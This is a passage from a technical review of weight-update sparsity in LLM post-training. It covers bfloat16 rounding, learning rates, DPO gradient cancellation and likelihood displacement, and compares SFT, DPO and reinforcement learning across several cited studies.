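The overlap was well above chance each time, including between DPO and a quite different method. Zhu and colleagues found something similar in five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same small model. In the matrices of one layer, both runs in a pair changed 55–60% of the weights that at least one of them changed, compared with 37–47% expected by chance.

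The overlap between runs may arise because some weights register a change more easily than others in any run, for instance because of bfloat16 rounding. This is a simpler explanation than that the base model contains a part reserved for alignment or reasoning, which training then finds. Two runs can also alter the same weight in opposite directions, which counts against a reserved part. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) compared the updates of separately trained reinforcement learning models layer by layer and found them nearly orthogonal, so the direction of one update barely helps predict the direction of the other.

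### Whether familiar data explains the sparsity

Mukherjee and colleagues conjecture that the main cause is training on data close to what the model would already write, which they call in-distribution data. This includes on-policy answers, and also outside answers if the model has already had SFT on the same data. The intuition is that a model needs little adjustment to learn from text that it already gives a high probability.

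Zhang and colleagues give this idea a mathematical form. They measure how sensitive the model's own answers are to each weight $\theta_i$:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\big(\partial \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\partial\theta_i\big)^2\Big]$$

This quantity is the diagonal Fisher information. They prove that the expected gradient for that weight, $g_i$, obeys

$$|g_i| \le S\,\sqrt{F_i}$$

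where $S$ depends on the training method. For on-policy reinforcement learning, $S^2$ is the average variance of the reward, so $S$ is at most 0.5 when rewards are 0 or 1. For SFT, $S^2$ is the average of $(\nu/\pi_\theta - 1)^2$ over the model's own answers, where $\nu$ is an answer's probability in the training data. Suppose one answer makes up half of the data for a prompt, but the model gives it a probability of 0.001. If that were the only prompt, this answer alone would add 0.001 × 499² ≈ 249 to $S^2$, which makes $S$ about 16. The bound therefore limits the gradients tightly in reinforcement learning and only loosely in SFT on unfamiliar answers.

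This supports the conjecture but doesn't establish it. A loose upper bound doesn't mean the gradients are large. With Adam, even a weight with a small gradient can move by about the learning rate at each step. Zhang and colleagues apply the bound to SFT, reinforcement learning and distillation from a teacher model, but not to DPO. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) offers a separate explanation for DPO, in which the gradients from the preferred and rejected answers largely cancel.

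The best evidence for the conjecture is a run of SFT on Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own filtered answers, which left 91.2% of the model's weights unchanged. In a published model trained by repeated rounds of the same procedure, RAFT++, 69.4% were unchanged. So the imitation loss does not always produce dense updates. It is unclear whether the familiar data explains this, because the paper does not report the learning rate or length of the 91.2% run, or how much the model improved.

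For the opposite case, preference tuning on unfamiliar data, Mukherjee and colleagues use Zephyr 7B beta, a chat model from Hugging Face. They write that DPO left 6.8% of its weights unchanged, but their table lists 7.7% for Zephyr and 6.8% for other rows. This discrepancy is trivial. A more serious problem is that they present Zephyr as a model that had DPO without prior SFT. According to its developers, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, the released model had one pass of SFT on a set of chat dialogues, with a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, followed by three passes of DPO at 5 × 10⁻⁷.

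The paper does not name the checkpoint that it compared with Zephyr. If it was the base model, Mistral 7B, the 7% describes SFT and DPO together, and SFT could account for nearly all of the change. If it was the SFT version, the 7% describes DPO alone, but on a model that had been through SFT after all. The first reading is much more likely. When Mukherjee and colleagues ran DPO on Tülu 3 for about 8,500 steps in their overlap experiment, 63.3% of the weights were still unchanged. Zephyr's DPO stage was shorter, at about 6,000 steps by a rough calculation from its data and batch size.

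Tunstall and colleagues tried DPO directly on the base model as a side experiment, but report that the model failed to learn from the feedback and performed terribly. Even a correct measurement of that model would provide little evidence about successful preference tuning, so the Zephyr row should not count as evidence in the argument.

ORPO is a better test of the conjecture, and the results go against it. The ORPO "beta" model started from the base version of Mistral 7B with no SFT stage, so no earlier fine-tuning had made the training data more probable under the model. The answers came from a fixed dataset and not from the model, and ORPO's loss includes the ordinary SFT loss. For all these reasons the update should have been dense, but 76.9% of the weights stayed the same. In the "alpha" version 53.2% stayed the same, which is still far more than in any of the SFT models. The conjecture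 might still be right if the dataset happened to resemble Mistral's own writing, but Mukherjee and colleagues did not measure how probable the training data was under the starting models. They labelled each run as in-distribution or not based on how its developers had trained the model.

The paper's evidence that the KL penalty does not explain the sparse updates looks firmer. The penalty discourages the model from moving away from the reference model, which was one of the better reasons to expect a small change from preference tuning. Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using GRPO and found that 69.8% of the weights were unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it. This comparison is direct but covers only one model and one training method. SimPO, which has no such penalty, also produced sparse updates. The penalty may still limit how far the model's answers move from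 the reference model's.

### What released checkpoints cannot show

Most of these figures come from models that different developers trained for their own purposes, so counts of changed weights can't separate the effect of the loss from the effects of other differences between the stages.

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, looked up the learning rates behind the checkpoints that Mukherjee and colleagues had used. The median was 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the SFT models, ten times the median of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the preference and reinforcement learning models. ORPO is again the exception. Its learning rate was 8 × 10⁻⁶, higher than that of either Tülu 3 SFT model, so the learning rate can't be the whole explanation. A shorter run might also be part of it.

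The number of training steps can make a large difference to how many weights change, even when the loss function stays the same. DPO changed 18.6% of the weights in the released Tülu 3 8B model, but 36.7% when Mukherjee and colleagues ran it for their overlap experiment. They used the same starting model and preference data, but 32 examples per batch instead of the developers' 128, which means about four times as many steps.

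Longer training does not always keep increasing the number of changed weights. In the PRIME run, the unchanged share fell early on and then levelled off near 80%. About 72% of the weights never changed, 20% ended up changed, and 8% changed and then returned to their starting values. DeepSeek-R1-Zero still had 86.0% of its weights unchanged from its base model after more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning on checkable problems.

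Piskorz and colleagues also ran the kind of controlled experiment that released checkpoints can't provide. They trained a Llama model with 1 billion weights to match the output probabilities of a larger teacher. In some runs the student wrote the answers, which made the data on-policy, and in others the teacher wrote them. The starting model, number of steps and other settings stayed the same. This table gives the share of weights that changed by less than 10⁻⁶, over three reasoning tasks:

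| Learning rate | Unchanged, across both sources of answers |
|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 85.3–89.6% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 51.9–60.0% |

The learning rate affected the number of weights that changed far more than whether the teacher or the student wrote the answers. In every matched comparison, training on the teacher's answers left at least as many weights unchanged as training on the student's own. This suggests that familiar data is not the main cause of sparse updates, because if it were, training on the student's own answers should have left clearly more weights unchanged.

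This was distillation rather than preference tuning, and the teacher came from the same model family, so its answers may have been fairly familiar to the student. The runs were also short, at 150 steps. Still, more than 85% of the weights were unchanged after training on another model's answers at twice the learning rate of Tülu 3's SFT stage. The dense updates in released SFT models may therefore be due in large part to the length of training, which was about 14,700 steps for Tülu 3 8B. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) attributes the effect of the learning rate to the number format, since bfloat16 rounds away updates too small for it to store.

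## Whether rounding explains the sparse updates, and what difference remains

Most of the counts in the previous section compare weights in bfloat16, a format too coarse to record some small changes. Rounding explains why so many weights are exactly the same after preference tuning or reinforcement learning, but not why supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes the same weights enough to register. Larger learning rates and longer training account for much of that difference. Some evidence also suggests that the methods change different parts of the weight matrices, but it is weaker than it first appears.

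### How bfloat16 loses small steps

A bfloat16 number uses one bit for its sign, eight for a power of two, and seven for its position between that power of two and the next. Seven bits allow 128 evenly spaced values in each such interval. Between 1/64 (about 0.0156) and 1/32 (about 0.0313), neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart. Around 0.02, the closest available values are 0.01990, 0.02002 and 0.02014.

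Numbers that the format can't represent exactly are rounded to the nearest available value. The stored value of a weight at 0.02002 therefore changes only if the weight moves more than about 0.00006 in either direction. The gap between available values doubles at each power of two, so larger weights have to move further before their stored values change.

With the Adam optimizer, one step usually moves a weight by about the learning rate. This table shows how many steps in the same direction a weight needs to move from the centre of its cell to outside it. The smaller learning rate is typical of reinforcement learning, and the larger is the peak rate in Zephyr's SFT stage.

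| Weight near | Distance to edge of cell | Steps of 0.000003 | Steps of 0.00002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.000008 | about 3 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 0.00006 | about 20 | about 3 |
| 0.2 | 0.0005 | about 160 | about 24 |

*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* reports weight sizes for five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. Each model's median weight size was between 0.010 and 0.018. At a learning rate of 0.000003, about 95–98% of the weights were too large for one typical step to change their stored value.

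Adam divides a running average of the gradient by a running measure of its size, so the size of the gradient hardly affects the size of the update. An unchanged weight is therefore poor evidence that the weight was unimportant to training.

### Whether the small steps add up

Many training programs keep a second, 32-bit copy of every weight, called the master copy. The model computes with the bfloat16 version, but the optimizer adds each step to the master copy. About twenty small steps can then add up to enough that a weight near 0.02 rounds to the next bfloat16 value.

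Other programs save memory by adding each step directly to the bfloat16 weight and rounding immediately. Rounding after a small step returns the weight to its previous value, so small steps never add up. Twenty steps of 0.000003 would leave the weight unchanged, and so would 20,000. Even steps of 0.00002 would never move a weight near 0.02.

When a run has a master copy, a weight looks unchanged at the end only if its net movement was too small to change its rounded value. Steps don't all point the same way, so net movement grows more slowly than the number of steps. If each step went up or down at random, a weight would typically end up about $\sqrt{n}$ step lengths from its start after $n$ steps.

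With the Tülu 3 8B settings given earlier, this gives a typical movement of about 0.00002 during DPO and about 0.0006 during SFT. A weight near 0.02 must move by 0.00006 before its rounded value changes, so it would usually look unchanged after DPO and changed after SFT. These estimates are rough, because real steps are not random and learning rates usually fall during training, but they differ by a factor of nearly 30.

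### The same training in 32 bits

The most direct way to test whether rounding explains the sparse updates is to repeat the training at higher precision. Shenfeld and colleagues found sparse updates in their bfloat16 runs, then repeated the training in 32-bit. The 32-bit models performed identically on the task, but their updates were no longer sparse. So the models didn't need sparse updates to learn what they did, and sparsity can't be the reason that reinforcement learning forgets less.

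Large reinforcement learning systems often update the weights on one set of machines and generate answers on another, so the updated weights have to be sent between them. If few stored values change, the system can send only those. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* measured how many values changed during GRPO training on mathematics problems, using a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and no KL penalty. At each step, about 99% of the gradients were non-zero, but about 99% of the bfloat16 values stayed the same. A run with a 32-bit master copy of the weights gave a similar result, with over 99.4% unchanged per step.

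*SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared number formats within a single GRPO run on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights. The table gives the share of weights that changed between consecutive transfers.

| Format | Share of weights changed |
|---|---|
| 32-bit master copy | 99.46% |
| 16-bit float (FP16) | 2.43% |
| bfloat16 | 0.61% |
| 8-bit float (FP8) | 0.07% |

All four rows describe the same training, so only the number format can explain the differences. FP16 has three more bits of precision than bfloat16 and shows about four times as many changes. The bfloat16 figure was similar, at 0.60–0.70%, in four other kinds of reinforcement learning run.

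These figures cover a short stretch of training, so they don't conflict with the much lower sparsity of finished models. *Sparsity Curse* followed models with 1 and 4 billion weights through training with PPO, and the unchanged share fell gradually as training went on. A 32-bit weight also counts as changed after even a minuscule movement, so density in 32 bits is as poor a measure of how much a model has changed as sparsity in bfloat16.

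The learning rate largely determines how many changes survive rounding. In the data-transfer experiments, compressed updates for a 7-billion-weight model were about 79 times smaller than the full model at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, and about 130 times smaller at 1 × 10⁻⁶. GRPO became unstable above about 5 × 10⁻⁶ in that study, so sparse updates could partly be a side effect of the low learning rates needed to keep reinforcement learning stable. That limit isn't universal, since Shenfeld and colleagues trained with GRPO at 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵.

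### What rounding does to DPO

None of the 32-bit counts above is for DPO. The best evidence on how rounding affects DPO comes from Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*. To save compute, they looked for the best learning rate while training only the last few layers of a model, then scaled that rate for training the whole model. The right scaling depended on whether the run had a master copy.

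Their explanation starts from how much a single step reduces the loss when $k$ layers are trainable:

$$\text{reduction in loss} \approx \eta \cdot k \cdot \phi(\eta)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\phi$ is the share of the intended improvement that survives rounding. Chen and colleagues assume that the best learning rate keeps this product roughly constant as the number of trainable layers changes. With a master copy, rounding loses none of the improvement, so $\phi$ is 1 and the best $\eta$ is proportional to $1/k$. Without one, they argue that $\phi$ grows in proportion to $\eta$, because larger steps move more weights far enough to round to a new value. The product then contains $\eta^2 k$, and the best $\eta$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{k}$. Training four times as many layers should therefore cut the best rate to a quarter with a master copy and to a half without one.

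DPO, SFT and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards all roughly followed both rules in a Llama model with 1 billion weights and an OLMo 2 model with 7 billion. The best learning rate was higher without a master copy, especially for DPO, as expected if rounding discards small steps and larger ones have to compensate. When Chen and colleagues rounded up or down at random, in proportions that make the errors cancel on average, the $1/k$ rule held again even without a master copy.

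This is good evidence that rounding discards part of a DPO update at the learning rates that work best. It is only indirect evidence about sparsity, because Chen and colleagues did not count changed weights. It also gives no reason to think that rounding affects DPO differently from SFT, which followed the same two rules.

### What an exact count can show

In the main reply to the rounding explanation, Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding cannot be the whole cause of the sparsity, because the training software they used accumulates updates in 32 bits. They agree that bfloat16 makes updates look sparser, and most of the sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate in reinforcement learning. In their view, reinforcement learning makes its larger changes mostly in particular parts of the network, and rounding hides the smaller changes elsewhere.

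Zhu and colleagues still found a wide gap between reinforcement learning and SFT when they counted stored values that were exactly equal before and after training. This count avoids the problems of a fixed tolerance but not the effect of rounding, because a weight can move slightly and still round to the same bfloat16 value. The gap does show that weights moved less in the reinforcement learning models, relative to the spacing between bfloat16 values. A low learning rate could produce that result without any steering. The study used public checkpoints and does not report matching the learning rates, so the count can't show whether the gap comes from steering or a low learning rate.

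### Singular values and the shape of the update

Zhu and colleagues' case for steering rests more on which directions change. A weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another, and it stretches some input directions more than others. Its singular values are these stretching factors, and the full list of them is the matrix's spectrum. Consider this matrix:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

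Suppose a 2×2 diagonal matrix multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 0.1. Its largest singular value is 3, and its principal direction is the first coordinate. If training adds 0.1 to the lower-right entry, the matrix's response to the second coordinate doubles, but its largest singular value and principal direction stay the same. Training can therefore preserve a model's strongest directions and still change its response to some inputs considerably.

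Across several Qwen models, reinforcement learning left the spectrum almost unchanged and barely rotated the principal directions. SFT changed both much more. In one comparison, the SFT and reinforcement learning models started from the same 14-billion-weight base and had similar mathematics scores. Zhu and colleagues also found the same small changes in two preference-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, one trained with DPO and one with SimPO, but they did not include an SFT version of that model.

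A small update would produce this result whatever its direction. The measure that Zhu and colleagues use for the change in the spectrum can never exceed the relative size of the update:

$$\frac{\lVert \sigma(W+\Delta W) - \sigma(W)\rVert}{\lVert \sigma(W)\rVert} \;\le\; \frac{\lVert \Delta W\rVert}{\lVert W\rVert}$$

Here $\sigma(W)$ is the list of singular values, and the double bars mean Euclidean length. Shiromani's measurements therefore imply that, over the whole model, the spectrum shifted by at most about 0.09% in the DPO stage of Olmo 3 and at most about 16% in the SFT stage. A similar limit applies to the rotation of the principal directions. To show that preference tuning inherently changes the spectrum less than SFT does, a study would have to compare updates of equal size.

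The proposed mechanism also fits preference tuning poorly. In Zhu and colleagues' theory, training on the model's own current answers keeps its output probabilities from changing much at each step. This limits how far the weights can move and favours weight changes that affect the outputs least. DPO on a fixed dataset doesn't limit each step this way, yet the DPO model showed the same pattern. The data resembled the starting model's answers, which may have contributed to the pattern, but a small learning rate would be a simpler explanation.

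Shiromani's results are also hard to reconcile with the idea that preference tuning favours directions in which weight changes have little effect on the model's output. Relative to its size, the DPO update in Olmo 3 was far more effective than the SFT update at changing what the model writes.

### Which weights change

Zhu and colleagues also examined which individual weights changed. They approximated each weight matrix using only its strongest directions and called the largest entries of this approximation "principal weights". Reinforcement learning changed fewer of the principal weights and more of the smallest weights than chance would predict.

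Rounding predicts both findings. Small weights have narrow rounding intervals, so their stored values change easily. Principal weights tend to be large and have wide intervals. When Zhu and colleagues removed the small weights from the principal set, its overlap with the changed weights fell further, as rounding also predicts. We can also learn little about SFT from which weights changed, because a run that changes 97% of all weights must change nearly all of the principal ones too.

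Rounding may also explain why the same positions keep changing. Hu and colleagues found that by the tenth transfer of weights, about three-quarters of the positions that changed had already changed in an earlier transfer. Weights with narrow cells would change repeatedly whatever the model was learning, because a smaller update is enough to move them to a new rounded value.

In a more active test, Zhu and colleagues chose which weights reinforcement learning could alter. They trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on mathematics and averaged its accuracy over four tests:

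| Weights that training could change | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| All | 57.4% | 58.6% |
| Principal half | 53.8% | 55.4% |
| Other half | 55.4% | 56.9% |
| Smallest 59% | 56.7% | 57.8% |

Training the principal half worked worst, although it still reached most of the full model's accuracy. The two halves contain equally many weights, so the principal ones seem less useful for this kind of training. But at the learning rate used, 1 × 10⁻⁶, a weight near 0.02 needs about 60 steps in one direction before its rounded value changes. Large weights were therefore at a disadvantage, and repeating the experiment in 32 bits would show how much of the difference was due to rounding.

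An experiment by Zhu and colleagues is less exposed to this problem. They compared ordinary LoRA with PiSSA, a version that starts from the principal directions, at the same ranks and learning rates. In reinforcement learning, PiSSA brought no clear benefit and often collapsed sooner at high learning rates. This suggests that forcing changes into principal directions doesn't help reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, but the comparison did not include SFT or preference tuning.

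### The rotation experiment

To test whether the structure of the pretrained model determines where changes appear, Zhu and colleagues altered that structure in two layers of a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model. In each layer, they multiplied one attention matrix by a rotation and made a matching change to the next matrix, so that the two changes cancelled out. In one of the layers, they also shuffled the attention heads. These edits changed the individual weights in those layers but not the model's outputs.

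Zhu and colleagues then ran reinforcement learning and compared the positions that changed with those that changed in an unmodified model. The overlap fell to chance in the two altered layers and stayed high everywhere else. They take this as causal evidence that the pretrained model's geometry influences where the updates occur.

The experiment shows that the pattern depends on how the pretrained weights are arranged, not only on the function they compute, but it doesn't show that singular directions are responsible. This kind of rotation leaves a matrix's singular values unchanged and turns its singular directions along with everything else. It also changes which individual weights are large and which are small, and in bfloat16 a weight's size affects whether a change to it is visible. Shuffling the heads is even less informative because it moves weights to new positions, so the overlap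 would fall even if training changed exactly the same weights.

### Comparisons that match more of the training

*Scalpel vs. Hammer*, a 2025 workshop paper by Rajani, Gema and colleagues, compared GRPO with SFT by training one model on the same mathematics problems with each method. Both methods made their largest changes to the query and key weights, the parts of attention that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. SFT made larger changes overall and changed the feed-forward blocks of the middle layers more than GRPO did. Rajani and colleagues suspected that these extra changes damaged the model's factual knowledge, so they froze parts of the network during training. The results were inconclusive, with a gain on one difficult science test and losses on other benchmarks.

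*Sparsity Curse* covers a wider set of public models and shows that SFT and reinforcement learning models overlap in the share of weights left unchanged. At the fixed tolerance of 0.00001, 60% of the weights were unchanged in one SFT model, compared with only 47% in one reinforcement learning model. But SFT changed the output layer, which turns internal activations into token probabilities, much more than reinforcement learning did.

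The paper's counts also show how uncertain such figures are. For DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-weight model trained with GRPO, it reports that 77% of weights were unchanged, while Zhu and colleagues report 54%. The difference in tolerance can't explain the whole gap, because it can hide a stored change only in weights smaller than about 0.002, and only about one in sixteen weights is that small in the closely related Qwen2.5-1.5B. Both figures are still far above the 2.8% that both papers report for the preceding SFT stage.

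These studies bear on preference tuning only if they include it, and they can isolate the method only if the learning rates match:

| Study | Methods | Learning rates | Preference-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues | SFT, SimPO, RL | Overlapping ranges | SimPO, but no separate 32-bit result for it |
| *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* | RL | No SFT to match | None |
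| Hu and colleagues | RL | No SFT to match | None |
| Chen and colleagues | SFT, DPO, RL | Tuned separately in each setting | DPO, without counts of changed weights |
| Zhu and colleagues | SFT, RL, DPO, SimPO | No matching reported | DPO and SimPO, without an SFT counterpart |
| Rajani and colleagues | SFT, RL | "Similar hyperparameters" | None |
| *Sparsity Curse* | SFT, RL | No matching reported | None |

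No row compares the weight changes from SFT and preference tuning at equal learning rates, but Shiromani's controlled runs do. They measure the size of the update, which doesn't depend on counting exact matches. In those runs, the difference in update size between SFT and DPO nearly disappeared for the 7-billion-weight model at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, the rate Tülu 3 8B used for SFT.

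## Whether the preference loss itself makes changes local

Learning rates and training length explain much of why preference tuning changes fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but the loss could also matter. DPO trains on the contrast between two answers, so whatever the answers share should cancel out, and only the weights that distinguish them should change. This cancellation does occur, though often only partially, and some evidence suggests it makes DPO's gradients more concentrated than SFT's. But a concentrated gradient doesn't guarantee a local change in the model's output, since DPO can make the preferred answer less likely and raise the probability of answers that appear nowhere in its training data.

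### The gradient of the DPO loss

Let $m$ be the margin, $\beta\,[\log\rho_\theta(y_w) - \log\rho_\theta(y_l)]$, so that the DPO loss for one pair is $\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(m)$. The slope of this loss with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference model's probabilities are constants, so they drop out of the gradient of $m$. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[g_w - g_l\big]$$

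where $g_w$ is the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ and $g_l$ the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$. Each training step follows $g_w$, which pushes the preferred answer up, and goes against $g_l$, which pushes the rejected answer down.

The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.12 when the margin reaches 2, and 0.02 when it reaches 4. A pair therefore loses influence as the model learns it. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this factor the model could degenerate.

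The SFT gradient also shrinks as the probability of each example token approaches 1. In DPO, the shrinkage depends instead on how far the model has moved from the reference model. Suppose the reference model's log-probability is 30 higher for the rejected answer than for the preferred one, and training narrows this gap to 10. With β = 0.1, the margin is already 0.1 × 20 = 2, so the pair has lost three-quarters of its initial weight in the gradient, but the rejected answer is still about 22,000 times more likely than the preferred one under the trained model. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* calls this problem "premature satisfaction".

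### What cancels between two answers

Consider a preferred answer, "The capital of Australia is Canberra", and a rejected one, "The capital of Australia is Sydney". The log-probability of each answer is a sum over its words. The first five words are the same and follow the same text, so they contribute identical terms to both sums, and their gradients cancel exactly. Only the last word remains:

$$g_w - g_l = \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\text{Canberra}\mid c) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\text{Sydney}\mid c)$$

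Here $c$ is the prompt plus the shared opening. The model gives each possible next word a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The difference above pushes the logit of "Canberra" up and that of "Sydney" down by one unit each, and it doesn't directly push the logit of any other word. SFT on the preferred answer would train all six words, and at the last position it would push down the logit of every alternative to "Canberra" in proportion to that alternative's probability.

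This is the best case for locality. Even here other words can change, because the model computes every logit from the same weights.

If the two responses differ at the start, as in the preferred "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and the rejected "Sydney is the capital of Australia", the later words are the same but follow different text. Their gradients are similar but not equal, so they cancel only in part. Suppose the model gives "capital" a probability of 0.9 in the preferred sentence and 0.6 in the rejected one. The upward push on its logit is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and the downward push is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. To the extent that both contexts rely on the same weights, the net effect is downward, and "capital" becomes less likely even in the preferred sentence.

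*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this for a simplified model and two answers that differ in one word. One DPO step leaves the probability of the words before the difference unchanged, raises that of the preferred word, and lowers that of the shared words after it. The proof assumes that the model gives those later words at least as high a probability in the preferred answer as in the rejected one.

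They then trained GPT-2 to label the sentiment of tweets. When the answers were just "Positive" or "Negative", the preferred answer became more likely. When both answers continued with "sentiment", the preferred answer became less likely, and its probability fell further when both continued with "sentiment based on my judgement".

### From cancelling gradients to sparse updates

Sasaki and Sato (October 2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, developed the cancellation argument into a theory of why DPO changes few weights. They assume that the margin of each pair $i$ responds to a change in the weights, $\Delta\theta$, in a straight line:

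$$m_i \approx \langle\Phi_i, \Delta\theta\rangle, \qquad \Phi_i = \beta\,(g_w - g_l)\ \text{for pair } i \text{ at the starting weights}$$

The angle brackets stand for an inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the products. With this approximation, DPO becomes logistic regression, a standard method for separating two classes. The total update is a weighted sum of the vectors $\Phi_i$, and each pair's weight is its factor $\sigma(-m_i)$ summed over training.

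A known result about logistic regression then implies that, with very long training, the direction of the update converges to the maximum-margin direction. This direction makes the smallest margin in the dataset as large as possible for an update of a given length. Only the hardest pairs, called support pairs, determine it. If there are few support pairs and each $\Phi_i$ has few non-zero entries, the update must be sparse.

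The theorem requires that some single update rank every training pair correctly, that the straight-line approximation hold throughout, and that training follow the plain gradient in very small steps. Sasaki and Sato also assume that each $\Phi_i$ is sparse, which they check by measurement. The table gives the share of near-zero entries in a representative gradient vector and the share of total weight on the top tenth of 1,000 pairs.

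| Model | Near zero, DPO | Near zero, SFT | Weight on top tenth of pairs, first → last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (124M) | 91.3% | 3.9% | 10.9% → 39.6% |
| GPT-2 Medium (355M) | 94.8% | 4.3% | 11.0% → 43.7% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 90.9% | 19.7% | 11.2% → 43.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 92.5% | 16.4% | 11.8% → 52.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 92.1% | 13.6% | not given |

The GPT-2 models trained for 1,000 epochs (passes over the data) and the two larger models for three. After the first epoch, the weight was still spread almost evenly. Tülu 3's DPO stage made only one pass over its data but used far more pairs, so it is unclear how concentrated the weight would be in such a model.

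The theorem's limit on sparsity is also loose. With 100 training pairs, the calculated maximum was 11 support pairs for GPT-2 Medium and 14 for GPT-2 Small. If each pair affects 5% of the weights in GPT-2 Medium and 9% in GPT-2 Small, the support pairs could together affect more than half of GPT-2 Medium's weights and all of GPT-2 Small's.

### How far these measurements support the theory

The contrast between over 90% and 4–20% near-zero entries may partly reflect the different scales of the two vectors. The DPO vector includes the factor β, and the SFT vector does not. Sasaki and Sato give neither the value of β nor the threshold for "near zero". If β was 0.1, a common choice, that factor alone would make every DPO entry ten times smaller, and a fixed threshold would count more of them as near zero.

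The same issue affects their measure of interference between tasks, which estimates how much an update for one task shifts the margins on another. On GPT-2, interference was 11 to 35 times lower for DPO than for SFT. But the measure includes β only for DPO, so with β = 0.1 the scaling alone would make DPO's interference ten times lower.

A comparison that doesn't depend on scale also favours DPO. Sasaki and Sato averaged the gradient vectors for each task and took the largest 1% of entries. For each pair of tasks, they then calculated the share of positions in either set that appeared in both. This overlap was 11–25% for DPO and 49–68% for SFT. Some of the difference could be noise, because DPO subtracts two similar gradients, which leaves a weaker signal. Measuring the overlap between two halves of the same dataset would show how much.

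In the more practical merging test, Sasaki and Sato trained GPT-2 Medium separately on two tasks, added both weight updates to the original model, and chose the best overall scaling. When the tasks were helpfulness and harmlessness, merging lowered the SFT scores by 0.110 and 0.102, and the DPO scores by 0.027 and 0.026. With helpfulness and the UltraFeedback dataset, it lowered the SFT scores by 0.096 and 0.030, and the DPO scores by 0.036 and 0.014. This is good evidence that the DPO updates interfered with each other less than the SFT updates did, but only in one small model.

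Exact cancellation also requires the two answers to share an opening. Sasaki and Sato acknowledge that this source of sparsity may weaken or disappear when the answers have nothing in common. UltraFeedback's answers come from many different models, so they probably rarely share long openings. Something other than cancellation may partly explain the high proportions of near-zero values on that dataset.

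Even a concentrated gradient need not produce a concentrated update. The theory assumes plain gradient steps, but with Adam the size of a gradient hardly affects how far a weight moves, unless the gradient is so small that a stabilising constant in Adam's formula dominates. This may be why DPO updates were nearly as large as SFT updates in some of Shiromani's runs at matched learning rates.

### Why a preferred answer can become less likely

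As noted earlier, the DPO loss can fall while both answers become less likely. With β = 0.1, for example, these two changes produce the same margin:

| Change in log-probability, preferred | Change in log-probability, rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| +5 | −15 | 0.1 × (5 + 15) = 2 |
| −10 | −30 | 0.1 × (−10 + 30) = 2 |

The loss is the same in both rows, but in the second the preferred answer has become about 22,000 times less likely. In one of Sasaki and Sato's runs, the average log-probability of the preferred answers also fell, from −247 to −308 over 1,000 epochs, while that of the rejected answers fell further, from −259 to −437.

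Yuan and colleagues worked out when this happens. For a small step of plain gradient descent,

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w) \approx C\,\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l) \approx C\,\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \lVert g_l\rVert^2\big)$$

where $C$ is positive. Suppose $g_w$ has length 1, $g_l$ has length 2, and their inner product is 1.2. The preferred answer then changes by −0.2$C$ and the rejected answer by −2.8$C$. Both fall, but the margin grows. If $g_w$ were the longer vector, both could rise, which would be a problem when the rejected answer is dangerous.

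These formulas complicate the argument for locality. When two answers have similar gradients, the gradients mostly cancel, so the update is small. But similar gradients also have a large inner product, which is the condition for the preferred answer's probability to fall. The formulas are only approximate. In the GPT-2 sentiment test, they predicted that the probability of preferred answers with shared endings would rise, but it fell.

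A more general argument, which *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises, concludes that DPO inevitably makes preferred answers less likely. If the preferred answers are typical samples from the reference model, their average change in log-probability is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big] = -\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

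Because KL divergence can't be negative, no training method can raise the average log-probability of answers sampled from the reference model above its value under that model. Preferred answers in real data are not random samples from the reference model, so they don't have to become less likely, and in some experiments they became more likely.

### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment* to mean that the average log-probability of preferred answers falls while the preference loss falls. It can be harmless if the probability goes to equally good answers, such as "yes" in place of "Yes", but they call it catastrophic when the probability goes to much worse ones.

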